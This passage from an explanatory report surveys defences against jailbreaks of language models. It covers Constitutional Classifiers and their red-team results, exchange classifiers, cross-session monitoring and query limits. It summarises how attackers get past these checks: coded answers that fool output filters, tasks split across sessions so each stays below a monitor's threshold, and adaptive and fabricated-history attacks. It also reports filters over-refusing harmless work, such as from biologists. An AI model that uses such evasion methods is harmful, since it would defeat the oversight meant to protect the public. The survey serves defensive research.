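Here y_1 to y_t are the tokens so far, and τ is the threshold. A lower threshold stops harmful replies sooner but also interrupts more harmless ones. The service can't take back text it has already sent, so it has to stop harmful replies quickly. In one test, a programming error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and one attacker appeared to have broken the system as a result.

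Sharma and colleagues compared several layers of defence on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break their system:

| Defence | Share of prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and an input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training, an input filter and an output filter | 0.5% |

The sample is unfavourable to refusal training, which looks almost useless here. The testers were trying to get past filters, and many had reworded the forbidden questions until they sounded harmless. Such questions often get harmless answers, which also explains why so few prompts succeeded even without a defence. The table doesn't show what the output filter would achieve alone.

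An output filter is weak against an attacker who asks the model to disguise its answer. If the reply replaces chemical names with food names, a classifier that reads only the reply may classify it as a recipe.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The filters that Sharma and colleagues describe are part of an Anthropic system called Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what isn't. A language model uses the rules to write many examples of both kinds, and the classifiers learn from these examples. Anthropic can change the rules and retrain the classifiers to cover a new danger.

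The system is meant to stop only universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions about a subject such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without scientific training would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions, so an attack that works on only one or two would help much less.

In the first test, 183 people spent at least 3,000 hours trying to get the system to answer ten questions, with prizes of up to $15,000. They could use any method, including gradual conversations, and Anthropic had described the system's architecture to them. No one found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all ten questions even half as fully as an unprotected model would.

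That is a strong result against a well-informed attacker, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. The result also depends on what counts as success, and the defence looks much weaker against an attacker who needs only one answer. More than 30 of the submitted jailbreaks got a half-detailed answer to the easiest question, and four got one to the hardest.

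An improved version, designed to block information about chemical weapons, refused only 0.38% more ordinary traffic than the unprotected model and needed 23.7% more computing. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent tries could still succeed at least once up to 36% of the time. Refusals also depend on how much the filter covers. With the broader rules from the first test, which also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the refusal rate was about 1.74%.

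In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the system. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants could learn from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which real attackers would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them as soon as it noticed a weakness.

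### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), corrects the main weakness of separate filters by replacing the input filter with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. A reply about "food flavourings" is easier to recognise as coded if the classifier also reads the message that explained the code.

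Reading everything twice is expensive, so the final system works in two stages. The first is a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers the model has already computed while writing its reply. It checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger exchange classifier. The system then combines their scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

A false alarm from the probe alone therefore doesn't cause a refusal. It only triggers a more careful check.

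Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems, again by paying people to break them. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the old system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
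| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The last system withstood about 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. It also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but one vulnerability is too few to rank the systems. Even if it were no better than the old system, 198,000 attempts would turn up one or none about 12% of the time, assuming vulnerabilities occur independently. The drop in cost is much more certain than the drop in vulnerabilities.

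Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% from 2025. Relative to the old system in the table, the drop is just under a third, and both intermediate systems had even lower refusal rates. All these rates are far below the prototype's 44%. At 0.05%, a service with a million requests would refuse 500.

The paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the system with two exchange classifiers, but a footnote reports that outside experts found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Judging the system by the paid testers alone would therefore have overestimated its robustness. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026) reported a fully automated black-box attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.

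Anthropic has since faced the same trade-off between safety and false alarms with a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied the result was a real jailbreak. In a separate episode, a jailbreak technique led to recent US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that a new classifier blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would withstand an adaptive attack.

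Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened what it calls the safety margin, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. This blocked many harmless requests, particularly from biologists. The service sends blocked requests to a less capable model instead of leaving them unanswered, which makes a false alarm less disruptive but may still frustrate someone paying for the better model.

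### Monitoring across sessions and accounts

A defence that checks each conversation separately can miss an attack spread across several, even if it reads each one perfectly. Suppose a newspaper's assistant may give hints about a prize crossword but must not reveal the complete solution. Someone opens 30 sessions and asks for help with one clue in each. Every session looks like a request for a hint, but together they let the person assemble the complete solution.

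In general, a monitor that scores each conversation c_i separately raises an alarm only if

s(c_i) > τ for at least one i

An attacker who divides the task finely enough across conversations can keep every score below the threshold. A better classifier may detect smaller fragments, but it can't use evidence from conversations it doesn't receive, so the provider has to score conversations c_1 to c_n together.

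Rayhan and Jahan (2026), in *Transient Turn Injection*, built an automated attack based on this principle. An attacking model sends a question, reads the answer and writes the next question, for up to ten questions. Each question goes to the target as a new request with no history, so only the attacker has a record of the earlier exchanges. Storing or signing the history would make no difference, because there is no history to falsify. Rayhan and Jahan recommend that providers combine the context of related sessions. The Hephaestus toolkit in the Talos logs divided its work in a similar way.

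Monitoring an account over time also helps against repeated attempts. Anthropic suggests looking more closely at users who repeatedly set off its classifiers. Suppose an honest customer has 200 conversations a month, each with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm. If the alarms were independent, about one such customer in 6,500 would set off three or more in a month. An automated attack that learns from being blocked would set off three quickly.

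Real false alarms, however, are not independent. A chemist or security tester may set off the same filter every day while doing legitimate work, so an automatic limit of three would suspend the customers whose work most resembles an attack. Having people review these accounts can reduce the problem, but reviewers cost money and have to read customers' conversations. Combining sessions, like storing the history, also requires the provider to keep customers' data.

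A limit on queries works differently, since it restricts everyone without trying to identify attackers. Its effect can be large when a task has many steps. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps is then

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

If the attacker can try each step three times, the chance of success per step rises to 1 − 0.4^3, or 93.6%, and the chance of completing all ten steps rises to about 52%. This assumes that tries are independent and that the attacker can tell a good answer from a bad one, which may be difficult for a beginner. A filter that stops a fair share of individual requests may therefore need a query limit to be much use against a patient attacker.

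Query limits and account monitoring are both weaker against someone who opens many accounts. Payment details or network addresses may link some of them, but a determined group can vary those too. Someone who runs an open model avoids both defences.

### The case for testing with single messages

Luo and Han consider single-message tests worth running, even though some defences do badly in conversation. Their September 2026 study covers 19 attacks and 15 defences, and deliberately restricts the attacker to black-box, single-turn attacks. They argue that methods which work under these restrictions remain available to attackers with fewer restrictions.

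The logic is sound. Let A_1 be the set of attacks available to someone who can send one message, and A_2 the larger set available to someone who can also hold a conversation. For a defence D, let p(a, D) be the success rate of attack a. Because A_2 contains every attack in A_1,

max p(a, D) over A_1 ≤ max p(a, D) over A_2

If a single message defeats a defence, the defence is inadequate against every attacker who can send that message, and testing it with conversations as well is unnecessary. Single-turn tests use fewer resources and are easier to repeat, so they are a sensible way to reject weak defences early.

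When a defence succeeds against the attacks in A_1, the inequality puts no upper limit on the maximum over A_2, as circuit breakers demonstrate. A study may not even show that the defence works against single messages, because it can try only some of the attacks in A_1, and the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* often succeeded where earlier ones had failed.

Luo and Han's attacker is also less limited than "single-turn" suggests. No attack needs any earlier conversation, but the attacker has between 5 and 80 tries at every task, depending on the type of attack. They count a task as a success if any variant works on any try. This test is harder for a defence to pass than one with a single attempt, so a defence that fails it might still hold against an attacker whose account the provider suspends after a few refusals.

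Luo and Han conclude that no single defence is best everywhere and that well-chosen combinations do considerably better. Combinations also suit the wider range of attackers, because the defences fail in different places. An output filter can catch a harmful reply to a Crescendo prompt that passed the input filter because it looked harmless, and account monitoring can catch the repeated attempts an attacker needs to get past both. Combining defences helps less if the same trick defeats all of them, as a disguised answer might defeat two classifiers that both check only the output.

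### Defences by attacker

The results in the table come from different models, tasks and judges, so the percentages show roughly how each defence performed and should not be used to rank the defences. "Untested" means that no study named so far measured that defence separately against that attacker. An attacker with full knowledge of the design may have any level of access, and most results in that column come from prompt injection tests.

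| Defence | One message | Ordinary conversation | Fabricated history | Full knowledge of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on single messages | Useful: an input filter cut success from 14% to 2% on testers' prompts | Weak: GradSafe was no better than chance on Crescendo | Weak: a moderation filter passed most Dialogue Injection prompts | Weak: adaptive attacks beat four filters at least 71% of the time |
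| Refusal training | Mixed: stops familiar personas but not disguised requests | Varies: X-Teaming succeeded on 14% to 47% of tasks on four recent models | Weak: the Response Attack averaged 94.8% on models from 2024 and 2025 | Weak: adaptive attacks beat three training-based defences at least 96% of the time |
| Circuit breakers | Good against the attacks tested in 2024 (3.8%) | Weak (54.2%) | Weak: pasted conversations generally still worked | Probably weak, judging by other training-based defences |
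| Filter on outputs | Useful with an input filter: cut success from 2% to 0.5% | Untested alone | Untested alone | Weak when the attacker has the model disguise its answer |
| Classifier that reads the whole exchange | Strong against universal jailbreaks | Strong against universal jailbreaks: one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | Untested | Mixed: outside experts broke an intermediate version with automated tools |
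| Storing or signing the history | No effect | No effect | Stops invented assistant turns, but not pasted ones | Untested |
| Monitoring across sessions and accounts, with query limits | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
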